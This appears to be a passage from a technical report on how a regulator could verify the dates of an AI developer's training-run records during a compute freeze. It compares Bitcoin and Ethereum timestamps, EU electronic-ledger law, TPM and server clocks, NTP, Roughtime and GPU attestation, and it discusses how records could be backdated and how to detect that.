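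A block's time must be later than the median time of the previous blocks, so a miner who finds several in a row can make that median lag further behind true time. Lopp's *Bitcoin Timestamp Security* considers a miner who finds six in a row and gives each the earliest time allowed. By the sixth, the median is about two hours behind true time instead of the usual one. If blocks were arriving only once an hour, it would be six hours behind. By Lopp's formula, a miner with 1 per cent of the computing power would find six in a row about once every 19 million years, one with 20 per cent about every 108 days, and one with half about twice a day.

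A block's timestamp could plausibly be wrong by hours, but an error of weeks would be obvious. Miners with more than half of the network's computing power could hold timestamps back by advancing them only one second per block, but the timestamps can't fall behind faster than real time passes. To give a checkpoint from late April a February date, the miners would have had to start in February and continue for about two months, while every node could see that timestamps had almost stopped advancing.

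Todd proposes a rule for the error that a verifier should allow. It takes the latest time among N blocks, starting with the one that contains the record, and adds two hours:

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, t_N) + 2 hours

Todd assumes that an honest miner's clock is at most two hours slow, which allows for an error in changing to or from summer time or a faulty time server. If at least one of the N miners is honest, the record then must have existed by T, because that miner's block came after the record and its timestamp is at most two hours early.

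If dishonest miners have a share q of the computing power, the chance that they found all of N consecutive blocks is qᴺ. With half the power, they would find seven in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, and ten in a row about 0.1 per cent of the time. With 20 per cent of the power, the chance of six in a row is less than one in 10,000.

Tom Harding, another contributor to the mailing list, objected that dishonest miners could secretly build their own branch until it had N blocks. Todd replied that a branch with less work would not fool a verifier whose node follows the main chain, but conceded that the calculation assumes miners are unwilling to waste money on losing blocks. His reply holds for miners with 20 per cent of the mining power, but miners with half would sometimes build a branch with more work than the main chain, so the figures for that case are too optimistic.

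The exchange also shows why the regulator should run its own up-to-date node. If the regulator accepted block headers from the developer, a single block made to deceive it could support any number of false timestamps.

### Checking block times against an outside clock

Szalachowski (2018) argued in *Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* that miners could manipulate block times almost undetected. Nodes reject a block dated more than two hours ahead of their clocks, but this check is useful only when the block is new, so someone who downloads the chain years later has little assurance about the old times. In 2018, nodes also adjusted their clocks by up to 70 minutes towards the median time reported by other nodes, which gave attackers another way to interfere.

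Szalachowski's remedy uses an ordinary timestamp authority to put limits on when a block was made:

1. When a new block appears, the verifier combines its header with a random number, and the authority timestamps the hash of the two at T₀.
2. The verifier puts a hash of this token into a Bitcoin transaction, which a miner includes in the next block.
3. The verifier gets a second token for that block's header, dated T₁.

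The second block must have been created between T₀ and T₁, which are usually about ten minutes apart. If the time in the block's header falls outside those limits, that time is wrong. The random number prevents a dishonest miner from recognising the transaction and leaving it out.

The method requires a trusted timestamping authority, which the blockchain was supposed to replace. If both sides trust such an authority, the developer could ask it to timestamp run R's checkpoint directly. The method is more useful as a public service, since one organisation could check every block for everyone who has a record in it. The service would have to check each block when it is produced, because a token issued in June can't carry a February date.

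Bitcoin's developers have since changed one of the rules that Szalachowski analysed. *Nuke adjusted time from validation (attempt 2)* (dergoegge, 2023), which they accepted in January 2024, made nodes running the main software measure the two-hour limit against their own clocks. Other nodes can no longer shift the limit, but a node with a wrong clock is more likely to misapply it. The rule on early times did not change, so the allowance for run R stays the same.

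A second change is still pending. *Consensus Cleanup* (Poinsot and Corallo, 2024) proposes rules against the "timewarp" attack, in which a majority of miners falsify block times to make mining easier. Bitcoin resets mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks, about two weeks, based on how long those blocks appear to have taken. Under the proposal, the first block of each period could be dated no more than two hours before the previous block, and the last block no earlier than the first. This would make slowing the clock for long expensive, but a single block's timestamp could still be wrong by hours.

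The new rules have been active on a test network since early 2026 (Poinsot, 2026, *BIP 54 active on Bitcoin Inquisition*). In mid-November, developers were still reviewing code that enables the rules only for local testing (darosior, 2026, *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation*). Verifiers should therefore not rely on the rules yet.

### Dating run R's last checkpoint

Suppose the developer submits the hash of run R's last checkpoint to OpenTimestamps at noon UTC on 28 February. The root enters a block dated 14:40, and six more blocks follow. The latest time in any of the seven is 15:50, so Todd's rule gives 17:50. The regulator can conclude:

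*The file with this hash existed by 17:50 UTC on 28 February, provided that an honest miner found at least one of the seven blocks.*

The developer has to wait for those six further blocks before treating the proof as settled. They take about an hour on average, and Todd calculates that they arrive within two hours 98 per cent of the time. The developer should then download the full path and store it with the checkpoint. By June, thousands more blocks have followed, so the regulator does not need to wait.

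A hash submitted on the evening of 28 February might be too late. If the developer submits it at 19:00, it might enter a block dated 21:40, and the latest of the seven times might be 22:50. The existed-by date is then two hours later, at 00:50 on 1 March, after the freeze has begun. The developer may have finished on time, but this proof can't show it. A token from a timestamp authority could, because it would be accurate to about a second.

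Like an authority, a blockchain cannot show whether the developer also committed to other accounts of the run. But it can help establish not-before dates, because a block's hash is unpredictable and can therefore serve as a challenge value.

### Ethereum and permissioned ledgers

Ethereum, another large public blockchain, has more precise block times. In September 2022 it replaced mining with proof of stake, in which participants called validators deposit money and take turns adding blocks. The new design divides time into 12-second slots, and a block's slot number determines its time, so a validator can't choose the time. A validator can still publish a block late, but the others vote on the blocks they receive, and a late block risks losing to a competing one.

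An Ethereum block normally becomes final after about 13 minutes, once validators with two-thirds of the total deposits have voted for it. If a cautious regulator used the time of finality instead of the block's own time, the record's date would be only about 13 minutes later. If the developer had submitted its hash directly to Ethereum at 19:00 on 28 February, it would probably have had a usable date by 19:15.

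Ethereum's more precise timestamps depend on different assumptions from Bitcoin's. Validators who hold enough of the deposits could approve a false history, although any who voted for two conflicting versions would lose their deposits. Former validators who have withdrawn their deposits no longer face that penalty, and they could sign an alternative history without redoing a large amount of computation. A regulator starting a new Ethereum node therefore needs a recent block hash from a source it trusts. A new Bitcoin node can instead choose between competing chains by comparing the computation behind each.

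A permissioned ledger is a blockchain that only approved organisations can run, such as a group of AI companies or government agencies. It can be fast and have accurate clocks, but its operators can change an old entry without redoing large amounts of computation. If all of them agree, they can recreate and sign the whole chain with a new record in February's block.

How much such a ledger proves therefore depends on who runs it. One run by five AI developers would be weak evidence for any of them, since all five might want to be able to change an inconvenient date. One run jointly by two rival states would be much stronger evidence, because each state's copy would expose any change the other made. To give outsiders evidence too, the operators could regularly record the ledger's latest hash in the Bitcoin blockchain. If they later changed an older entry, the ledger would no longer match the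 recorded hash.

### Choosing between a blockchain and an authority

| Method | Error to allow | Wait before the date is safe | Who could falsify the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | About a second | None | The authority, or a thief with its key |
| Bitcoin, through OpenTimestamps | Two to four hours | A few hours | Miners with more than half the computing power |
| Ethereum | Up to about 15 minutes | About 13 minutes | Validators with most of the deposits |
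| Permissioned ledger | Depends on the operators' clocks | Usually seconds | The operators acting together |

A public blockchain is the better choice when the two sides have no authority they both trust. In an agreement between rival states, neither would want to accept timestamps from a company that the other could pressure. With Bitcoin, each state can run its own node and check the other's timestamps without anyone's permission. The proof also contains only hashes, so it doesn't depend on an authority's signing key that could be stolen or a certificate that could expire, though a break in the hash function would still be a problem.

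A timestamping authority is better for deadlines measured in hours, such as a 24-hour limit for reporting an incident, where a three-hour error could change whether a report counts as late. It also gives the developer a complete proof immediately.

Using both an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Bitcoin timestamp costs almost nothing. Todd designed the OpenTimestamps format so that one proof could eventually include evidence from several blockchains and from RFC 3161 authorities. For run R, the authority's token would give the time to the second, and the Bitcoin record would make backdating harder, as a transparency log does.

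### Electronic ledgers in EU law

EU law favours a timestamping authority over a blockchain for proving dates. Sorge and Leicht (2022) suggest that blockchains and the EU's electronic timestamps are interchangeable to some extent, because a blockchain can preserve data and the order in which people stored it. A 2024 amendment to the eIDAS Regulation added a category for electronic ledgers but gave them a different legal presumption from timestamps.

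Under Article 45k, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 45k Legal effects of electronic ledgers* (2024), a court can't reject a ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or not "qualified". For a qualified ledger, the court must presume that the records are intact and in the correct chronological order. The article contains no presumption that their dates and times are accurate, although an earlier draft had one, according to slides by BIT4ID, a digital identity company.

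If a qualified ledger listed run R's checkpoint before a record of the freeze agreement, an EU court would presume that the order was correct. The developer would also need a qualified timestamp for the court to presume that the checkpoint's entry dated from 28 February.

Bitcoin and Ethereum don't meet the requirements for a qualified ledger. Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* states that one or more qualified trust service providers must create and manage the ledger, and neither blockchain has such a provider. A Bitcoin timestamp is still admissible, but the developer would have to persuade the court that the date is right, probably with an expert witness. A permissioned ledger could qualify if its operators were qualified trust service providers.

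The European Commission had to list reference standards for qualified ledgers by 21 May 2025 but adopted the list only on 16 December, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2531. The regulation took effect on 6 January 2026, 20 days after the publication date given in Europalov's *eIDAS-forordningen* (2025), a Norwegian page on EU law. Providers must link the records with hashes and state how long users should wait before treating an entry as final. Users must sign or seal their own records under a qualified certificate, so the ledger also shows who submitted each one. This would help a regulator find a developer's other commitments, at least in the same ledger.

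*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2164* (2025) describes an updated format for the EU's official lists of trusted providers, which can now include qualified ledgers. A regulator should check that the provider was listed for its ledger service on the day it recorded run R. A provider approved only to issue timestamps or signatures does not have the legal presumption for its ledger.

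## Relying on a computer's own clock and on time received over a network

Timestamp authorities and blockchains date only the records that someone sends them, and most of run R's records never leave the data centre. Its training log may list tens of thousands of steps, each with a time from a server's own clock. A regulator checking whether the chips were busy on 2 March has to decide how far to trust those times. A timestamp authority also needs a correct clock. Both the servers and the authority depend on clocks that run by themselves and on time oracles, which are outside sources that supply the time.

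### What keeps time in a server

Nearly every clock in a server counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal. The crystal in a typical battery-backed clock vibrates 32,768 times a second, so the clock advances one second each time it counts that many. A server has several clocks, and its owner can change all of them.

| Clock | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed clock | Keeps the date and time while the server is off | An administrator, or anyone who can open the case and remove the battery |
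| Cycle counter | Counts up inside the processor, with no calendar date | The operating system, and on a virtual machine also the software that hosts it |
| System clock | Supplies the times in files and logs | An administrator |

When a server starts, it usually sets its system clock from the battery-backed clock. The system clock then advances with the cycle counter and follows corrections from the network. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the counter on recent Intel processors runs at a fixed rate even when the processor changes speed. But the operating system can overwrite the counter, and a host can shift or scale the count that its virtual machines read.

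If the developer sets these clocks back before a run starts, the software will automatically write false dates into the log, and the log will pass any check for later tampering.

### How far a clock drifts

Drift is the rate at which a clock gains or loses against true time. Engineers give it in microseconds per second, which is the same as parts per million. Bettinger and colleagues use a limit of 15 microseconds per second, a standard tolerance for network time. At that rate a clock that nobody corrects is wrong by

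15 × 10⁻⁶ × 86,400 s ≈ 1.3 s after a day, and 1.3 s × 90 ≈ 117 s after 90 days.

That is negligible for a freeze, but cheaper crystals are less accurate. The chip maker NXP gives the example of a crystal that runs 50 parts per million slow from the start and so loses about six and a half minutes in 90 days. Temperature and ageing add further errors. The clock's circuit can correct for the manufacturing error because it is constant, but the temperature error changes with the weather and the cooling system.

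A verifier that has checked a clock once can calculate how far to trust it later. Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, give the rule. If the check was accurate to within σ seconds and the clock drifts by at most φ seconds per second, then after d seconds the error is at most

σ + dφ

If the regulator compares a server's clock with its own on 1 March, to within 0.05 seconds, and the server's clock drifts by 15 microseconds per second, the error on 29 May will still be under two minutes. This estimate holds only if nobody has changed the clock in the meantime, and the regulator cannot tell from the clock itself whether anyone has.

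### The signed clock in a Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, common in modern servers, that stores keys and signs statements with them. It also has its own clock. Someone can give the TPM a challenge value or the hash of a file, and it will sign this together with its clock reading. wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO* lists the four values in the reading:

- **Clock** is the number of milliseconds for which the chip has had power since its owner last cleared it.
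- **Reset count** is the number of full restarts since the owner last cleared the chip.
- **Restart count** is the number of times the computer has resumed from sleep or hibernation since the last reset.
- **Safe** is a yes-or-no flag. It is "no" if the chip may already have reported a higher clock value, which can happen after a sudden power cut because the chip saves its clock only at intervals.

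The chip's clock counts time only while the chip has power, so its readings don't give calendar dates. A reading of 18 billion milliseconds means that the chip has counted 5,000 powered-on hours, which could have ended in any year. To convert readings into dates, the verifier needs an outside anchor, one reading whose true time it knows.

Suppose the regulator sends the developer a challenge value at noon UTC on 28 February and within seconds receives a signed reading of 5,000 hours and a reset count of 12. Later, the developer produces a signed record with a reading of 5,240 hours and the same reset count. The difference is 240 hours, or ten days, so the record apparently dates from noon on 10 March.

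If the reset count were 13, the regulator could not draw that conclusion, because the TPM's clock stops when the power is off. The server might have been in storage for all of March and made the record in April. The clock reading would be the same in both cases, and only the reset count would show that the power had been off.

The owner also has some control over the clock. In reference code from the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), the owner can set the clock forward but not back. Clearing the chip resets the clock and both counters to zero, which the regulator would notice from the next reading.

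The owner can also change the clock's speed. The software documentation in *Class TPM2_ClockRateAdjust_REQUEST* describes a command that lets anyone with the owner's or the platform's authorisation speed up or slow down the clock to bring it closer to real time. According to Bettinger and colleagues, an attacker who misconfigures a TPM can make its clock drift by up to 32.5 per cent in either direction. Over 90 days, that drift would add up to about 29 days.

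Bettinger and colleagues cite the TPM specification for this figure, not an experiment, so it is evidence of what a badly set chip might do rather than of how TPMs in data centres usually behave. The list of changes in the 2019 edition of the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* includes a requirement that the clock be accurate even without a reliable external clock. A cautious regulator should still plan for the worst case, since the developer holds the authorisation.

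In the worst case, the 240 hours on the TPM's clock could be between 181 and 356 hours of real time, which puts the record between 8 and 15 March. A second challenge removes most of this uncertainty. If the regulator repeats the challenge at noon on 11 March and the clock reads 5,264 hours, the record at 5,240 hours must date from between the two challenges. This is true whatever the clock's speed, and even if someone moved the clock forward, because it can't go back unless the owner clears the chip or the power fails. With daily challenges, the regulator can date any record from that TPM to within a day without relying on the clock's rate.

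### Getting the time from a network server

Servers correct their clocks mainly with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which dates from 1985. The client, here one of the developer's servers, exchanges two short messages with a time server and collects four times:

- T₁, when the client sends its request, by the client's clock
- T₂, when the request arrives, by the time server's clock
- T₃, when the time server sends its reply, by the time server's clock
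- T₄, when the reply arrives, by the client's clock

The client then estimates how far its clock is behind the time server's:

θ = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

Suppose both clocks are right, each message takes 20 milliseconds, and the time server takes 1 millisecond to reply. If T₁ = 0, then T₂ = 20, T₃ = 21 and T₄ = 41. The formula gives (20 − 20) / 2 = 0, so the client does not adjust its clock.

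The formula works only if both messages take equally long, so that their travel times cancel out. If someone delays the request by d milliseconds, T₂, T₃ and T₄ all rise by d, and the formula gives (20 + d − 20) / 2 = d/2. The client then moves its clock forward by d/2, as if it were slow. If someone delays the reply instead, only T₄ rises, and the client moves its clock back by d/2. A one-way delay of ten seconds therefore shifts the clock by five seconds.

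If the request takes a and the reply takes b, the error is (a − b) / 2, which can never exceed half the total travel time a + b. The client can calculate that total as (T₄ − T₁) − (T₃ − T₂) and ignore slow exchanges. An attacker who wanted to set a clock back by two months with one delayed reply would have to hold the reply for four months. Delaying replies is therefore an impractical way to make an April training run appear to have happened in February, but delays do matter when a verifier wants to order events that are seconds apart.

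A false time server is a much easier way to do that. *NTS* (Obleukhov, 2026), an account of Meta's public time service, describes the reply in ordinary NTP as 48 bytes with no signature and no proof of who sent it. Anyone on the path between the client and the time server can replace it. The developer doesn't need to replace replies, because it decides which time server its machines use and can run one itself.

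Time servers can also give the wrong time by accident. On 19 November 2012, two of the US Naval Observatory's public time servers gave the year as 2000 for about an hour, and some computers that relied on them changed their clocks to match. Computers that compared several unrelated sources could reject the wrong date.

### What Network Time Security adds

Network Time Security (NTS) is an extension to NTP that protects its messages from forgery. As Obleukhov describes it, the client first opens an encrypted connection to a server, checks the server's certificate and agrees on secret keys. The server also gives the client eight cookies, which are encrypted packages that let the time server recover the keys without storing anything about the client. The client and the time server then exchange ordinary NTP messages with extra fields. Each request contains a new identifier, a cookie and a code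 computed with a secret key, and the reply must contain the same identifier and its own valid code.

The check protects only against forged replies, which fail because the forger doesn't have the key, and old replies, which fail because they have the wrong identifier.

NTS can't prevent delays. Bettinger and colleagues assume an authenticated time server and still allow for an attacker who delays messages in one direction. NTS also doesn't show whether the server's time is right. Ladd and Dansarie point out that it has no mechanism for observing whether servers behave correctly, so a client could receive a time that is authenticated but wrong.

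NTS also gives the regulator no evidence that it can check afterwards. It protects the developer from outsiders, but the client and server share secret keys, so the developer could have forged the authentication code on any reply. A saved reply that the developer shows the regulator in June therefore can't prove when anything happened in February.

A client that is starting up also has to know the time before it can check whether the server's certificate has expired. Obleukhov describes two common workarounds and considers both bad. Some devices skip the check until they have set their clocks, which leaves them unprotected while they do so. Alternatively, issuers date certificates a few minutes early and clients accept a wider range of dates. A verifier looking for backdated certificates should therefore ignore a gap of a few minutes. A wrong clock is more disruptive when certificates have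 shorter lifetimes. The maximum lifetime of a new public website certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029.

### How satellite time can be wrong

Many time servers get their time from navigation satellites such as GPS, which carry atomic clocks. A receiver calculates its position and the time together, normally using signals from at least four satellites. The time is accurate to well under a microsecond, which makes a satellite receiver an attractive source for a data centre.

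GPS signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, and the ordinary civilian signal has no authentication. A transmitter near the antenna can drown out the real signals and give the receiver a time earlier or later than the true one. Jamming only blocks the signals, which leaves the receiver running on its own oscillator, and the error in its time grows as the oscillator drifts.

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, broadcasts extra data that lets receivers check that its messages are genuine. This stops an attacker from inventing messages, but not from replaying a recording of real ones, because the recording includes the real authentication data. If a receiver had no other source of time, a recording made in February and replayed in April could set its clock to February. Galileo's check therefore requires the receiver to start with a roughly correct clock,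 which is much the same problem as with NTS certificates.

Satellite receivers can also give the wrong time when nobody is attacking them. The original GPS message numbers the weeks from 0 to 1,023 and then starts again, most recently in April 2019. A receiver whose software doesn't allow for this can give a date that is 1,024 weeks, or almost 20 years, too early.

For run R, the main weakness is that the developer owns the antenna, the cable and the receiver. The regulator should trust a satellite clock in the developer's building no more than the developer's other clocks, unless the regulator installed and sealed it.

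### Catching a false time with Roughtime

Roughtime is a newer protocol that is less precise but provides evidence of the time. The server signs each reply, so anyone can check it later. The reply gives a time M and a radius r, both in whole seconds, and the server certifies that the true time was within r seconds of M when it handled the request. The signature also covers a random number from the client's request, so the server can't have prepared the reply in advance.

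One signed reply could still be false. Ladd and Dansarie therefore have the client query at least three servers, which different parties must run, and chain the requests together. The first request contains a random number. Each later request contains the hash

H(previous reply, new random number)

Nobody could have computed this hash before the previous reply existed, so the chain proves the order in which the servers replied. For any reply i that came before a reply j, the times must satisfy

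Mᵢ − rᵢ ≤ Mⱼ + rⱼ

In other words, the earliest time that the first reply allows can't be later than the latest time that the second reply allows.

Suppose the client queries servers A, B and C at noon, each with a radius of 3 seconds, and C's clock is three hours slow. B replies 12:00:01, and C then replies 09:00:02. B's reply means the time is 11:59:58 or later, but C's means it is 09:00:05 or earlier, so the two replies contradict each other.

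If C were three hours fast, it would reply 15:00:02. This doesn't contradict the earlier replies, because a later reply should have a later time. The client therefore queries the same servers again. A now replies 12:00:03, which contradicts C's reply, because that reply ruled out any time before 14:59:59.

The client can publish the whole chain as a malfeasance report, which anyone can check without trusting the client. The report proves that at least one server signed a false time, but not which one. If two independent servers agree and the third is three hours off, the third is fairly clearly at fault. If all three collude, they can sign the same false time and leave no contradiction in the chain. The regulator should choose the servers itself, since a developer could pick ones that would collude with it.

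Ladd and Dansarie advise servers to deliberately send a few wrong times with invalid signatures, to make sure that clients check the signatures. A developer's log that contains such replies is therefore not suspicious. Only a false time with a valid signature counts as malfeasance.

The developer could also use Roughtime to date run R's last checkpoint, by hashing the checkpoint with some random bytes and using the result in place of the first random number. The server's signed reply would show that the hash existed by M + r, much like a token from a timestamp authority. It would also have a similar weakness, because Roughtime servers sign with temporary keys. Ladd and Dansarie warn that a thief who steals one, even after it expires, can sign false times from the period when it was valid. They also note that the only signature scheme in this version will not withstand quantum computers, so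 the developer would have to renew the proof before those computers can break it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, approved the Roughtime protocol as an Experimental RFC on 17 March 2026. In *Document Action*, a post to a mailing list about printing standards, McDonald (2026) wrote that cloud companies already use Roughtime widely and that it is accurate to within about ten seconds, which is good enough for checking certificates.

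Roughtime has been approved, but minutes from an IETF (2026) meeting on 21 July list it as still with the RFC Editor, who prepares the final text for publication. The IETF (2026) mailing list for time protocols announced a different standard, RFC 10030, in August, but had not announced an RFC for Roughtime by 1 October. The minutes also report that programs built to different drafts had trouble working together, so a regulator that wants to use Roughtime now should specify the draft version, which is number 19.

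The draft also doesn't cover maintaining the list of trusted servers or deciding what happens to a server that signs a false time, though it calls this work essential for security. In review comments on the IETF's *Roughtime* (2026) page, Roman Danyliw objected that it isn't clear what implementers are supposed to do with that warning. Two states that wanted to rely on Roughtime would have to agree on the list and the penalties themselves.

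### What to ask the developer for

A regulator that has to rely on the developer's clocks should ask for several independent time sources. Three is a sensible minimum, because if only two disagree, it can't tell which is wrong. The sources should have different owners and, if possible, get their time in different ways, because three NTP servers that all take their time from GPS would repeat any GPS fault. The regulator should run at least one source itself, for example by sending a challenge value every day for the TPMs to sign.

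The regulator should also ask for the logged offsets, meaning the difference between each server's clock and each source at every check, along with the four NTP times. In a genuine log, the offsets vary by fractions of a millisecond or a few milliseconds as temperature and network traffic change. If an engineer had set a clock back by two months, the log would show a huge step or a gap during which the time software was off. The developer could rewrite the log afterwards to hide this, so the regulator should require a daily timestamp on it.

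Comparing logs from different servers can also help reveal a clock that was changed. The servers in a large training run constantly exchange data, and their logs should agree on when each exchange took place. If someone set all the clocks back together, the logs would still agree with each other but would disagree with any outside source.

Finally, the developer should explain every reset. Suppose the regulator has signed TPM readings from the start and end of the 90-day (2,160-hour) freeze, and they show that the clock advanced by 2,148 hours while the reset count rose from 12 to 15. The developer should be able to list three shutdowns that add up to about 12 hours, with maintenance or power records for each. If its records account for only two hours, about ten hours remain unexplained.

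Before drawing conclusions from the missing hours, the regulator should measure how fast that TPM's clock runs, using two signed readings with no reset between them. A clock that runs half a per cent slow would lose almost 11 hours over the freeze even if the server never shut down. If the clock runs at the right speed, the regulator should compare the gap with those on other servers. An unrecorded repair may explain a gap on one machine, but if the whole cluster shows the same gap, the regulator should inspect the data centre's power records.

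## Relying on timestamps signed inside a trusted execution environment

A server's owner can alter every clock in it, so a regulator might want timestamps signed inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer could run a small logging program inside the TEE, where its own engineers couldn't tamper with it, and the program could sign each entry in run R's log together with the time. The signature would show which program produced the entry, but the time would only be as reliable as the program's source for it, which is usually outside the TEE.

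### What a TEE protects

A TEE encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never holds, so the owner can't read or change the program while it runs. Attestation gives outsiders evidence of this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware signs a measurement, essentially a hash, of the software loaded at launch, with a signature that can be traced to the chip's maker. A regulator can compare the hash with that of a program it has inspected.

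Without that comparison, the attestation proves little about the dates, because a TEE protects whatever program the developer loads into it. If the developer wrote a logging program that subtracted two months from every date, the attestation would still be genuine.

Even a program that works as intended depends on the machine's owner for the time. The owner decides when the program runs and can delay its network messages. On many processors, the owner can also change the cycle counter that the program would use to measure time for itself.

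Pauses are a particular problem because they can leave the program with an out-of-date time. Suppose the program gets the correct time from a time server at noon on 28 February, and the operating system then suspends it for a week. When the program resumes, its latest time reading is still noon on 28 February, and it could sign a March record with that date.

Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (*Triad*, 2023) measured how long a program protected by Intel's SGX could run before the operating system interrupted it. The longest stretch was about 1.58 seconds, on a system they had tuned to interrupt less often. Bettinger and colleagues later extended this to more than five minutes by reserving a processor core for the program, but that is still far too short to keep track of the date through a seven-week training run.

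### Who can alter the time in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP

Intel's SGX shields a single program, called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the hypervisor, the software that hosts it. Bettinger and colleagues describe how each treats the cycle counter:

| TEE | What it shields | Who can alter the count it reads |
|---|---|---|
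| SGX, first generation | One program | The operating system, which passes on every reading |
| SGX, second generation | One program | The operating system, while the program is paused; the hypervisor, by shifting or scaling the count |
| TDX | A virtual machine | Nobody undetected: the virtual machine can't write to the counter, and a shift by the hypervisor causes an error when the machine resumes |
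| SEV-SNP with SecureTSC | A virtual machine | Not the hypervisor or other virtual machines, whose changes don't affect it |

TDX and SEV-SNP therefore provide a fairly trustworthy measure of elapsed time, but not the date. The virtual machine still has to get the date from a network server or from its administrator, who in run R works for the developer. The regulator would have to approve software that takes the time only from specified servers and doesn't let the administrator change it.

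The regulator also has much more software to approve with TDX or SEV-SNP, because it has to consider a complete operating system. With SGX, it could inspect one small logging program.

### Dates in Nvidia's GPU attestations

Training runs do most of their computation on graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia has offered TEE protection for its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that this protection works only together with a processor TEE such as TDX or SEV-SNP. A verifier therefore needs two signed reports, one from the processor about the virtual machine's software and one from the GPU about itself.

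*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a verifier checks a GPU:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a challenge value.
2. The GPU puts the value in a report on its own state and signs the report with its attestation key.
3. The verifier checks that the key's certificates lead back to Nvidia, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked.
4. It compares the hashes in the report with the expected ones.

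Gu and colleagues found that the report contains data identifying the driver and firmware, along with 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting.

A successful check shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU had the expected firmware and settings when it answered, but it doesn't date a training run. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that the company's software reports after the check, including the driver version, whether the hashes match and whether the challenge value is correct. The only dates on the list are certificate expiry dates, and nothing on it shows which workload the GPU ran, when it ran, or for how long.

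For run R, the regulator would have to supply the challenge value itself. In the procedures that *EnclaveX* and Gu et al. describe, the verifier is a program inside the protected virtual machine. That suits a cloud customer who wants to check a rented GPU before sending it secrets, but the virtual machine in run R belongs to the developer.

A date is often added later, when an online service checks the reports. NVIDIA runs a service that checks GPU evidence and issues a signed token with the result. Intel runs one that checks TDX reports and forwards any GPU evidence to NVIDIA's. Intel lists the token's issue time as a field its service inserts, rather than one it receives from the machine. IETF's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (July 2026), a draft standard for joint attestation, likewise defines this field as the time of issue and makes the challenge value optional.

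The token's date is therefore when the check took place, according to the service's clock. As with Roughtime, the developer could have had the service date run R's last checkpoint by using the checkpoint's hash as the challenge value, though the regulator would have to trust the service to rely on that date.

A token's time fields are easy to misread. A sample token from Google Cloud was issued at 15:45:50 UTC on 10 May 2024 and expires exactly an hour later, but its "not before" time is 1 November 2023, more than six months before it was issued. The "not before" time is only the earliest time at which recipients should accept the token. A regulator could mistake it for evidence that a machine or training run started after that date.

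### Live and stored attestations

In a live attestation, the chip signs a response to a challenge value that the verifier has just sent. If the regulator sends a value at 12:00:00 and receives the signed response at 12:00:05, it knows from its own clock, without relying on the developer's clocks, that the chip signed during those five seconds.

A stored attestation is one that the developer obtained earlier, such as a token from February that it shows the regulator in June. If the attestation doesn't contain a challenge value that the regulator recognises, its only date is the timestamp inside it, which is no more reliable than the clock that supplied it and the key that signed it.

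Live attestations have a different limit, which is that they cover only the present. A GPU that gives a perfect answer in June could have run anything in April. Even a fresh answer can contain old information, as in Barker's example of an old message signed together with a new random number. According to IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general guide to attestation, the verifier can limit the age of a reported value only if it trusts the program to measure elapsed time:

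age ≤ (time of answer − time of challenge) + Δ

Here Δ is the time that, according to the program, passed between generating the value and signing it.

Suppose the regulator sends its challenge at noon on 10 March and gets an answer five seconds later. The logging program reports that it hashed run R's last checkpoint exactly 240 hours before signing. If its clock is accurate, it hashed the checkpoint within five seconds of noon on 28 February. But if its clock runs 10 per cent fast, the real interval was about 218 hours, and it hashed the checkpoint on the morning of 1 March, after the freeze had begun.

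Stored attestations are much better evidence if the developer includes a public challenge value published on the day of signing and has the signed result timestamped outside the data centre a few minutes later. The regulator can later confirm that the chip signed after the challenge value was published and before the outside timestamp, without relying on any clock in the data centre.

To check thousands of chips, the regulator could broadcast one challenge value a day instead of sending each chip its own. The IETF guide calls such a value an epoch ID and warns that an attacker can delay it or keep it from some machines. The developer could withhold the value for 1 March from a few servers, which would keep signing with the value for 28 February. The regulator can guard against this by setting a deadline for answers to each day's value and rejecting late ones.

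### Keeping time inside an enclave

An enclave that could keep reliable time by itself would need fewer outside checks. Intel offered SGX enclaves a trusted-time function until 2020, and researchers have since tried to replace it.

*T3E* (Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen, 2023) uses the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs readings of its own clock. As Bettinger and colleagues explain, a verified reading takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to obtain, so T3E lets the enclave use each reading a fixed number of times before it must wait for a new one. If the owner holds readings back to make the enclave's time stale, the program slows down, and its users may notice.

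Suppose each reading can be used 100 times. A program that checks the time 1,000 times a second uses up a reading in a tenth of a second, so it almost stops if the owner delivers a new one only every ten seconds. But a training program that logs one entry a minute could use the same reading for 100 minutes without stopping. No customer is waiting for the training program's answers either, so T3E's alarm is a poor fit for run R. The owner can also make the TPM's clock run fast or slow.

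Fernandez and colleagues' Triad uses three enclaves on different machines, each keeping time with its processor's counter. After an interruption, an enclave marks its time as suspect and requests the time from another enclave. If all three are suspect at once, they get the time from an outside time server. To detect changes to the counter's speed, each enclave also counts how many simple instructions it completes in two milliseconds, and shuts down if the result differs from the counter by more than 5 per cent.

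In a 500-second test of Triad, the enclaves took about 307 million timestamps from their own counters, about 1,730 from each other and one from the outside server. The average errors were well under a millisecond, but the largest error was 28 milliseconds. Fernandez and colleagues therefore advise treating events within tens of milliseconds of each other as simultaneous. That precision would be enough for any rule on AI training, but they did not test Triad under attack.

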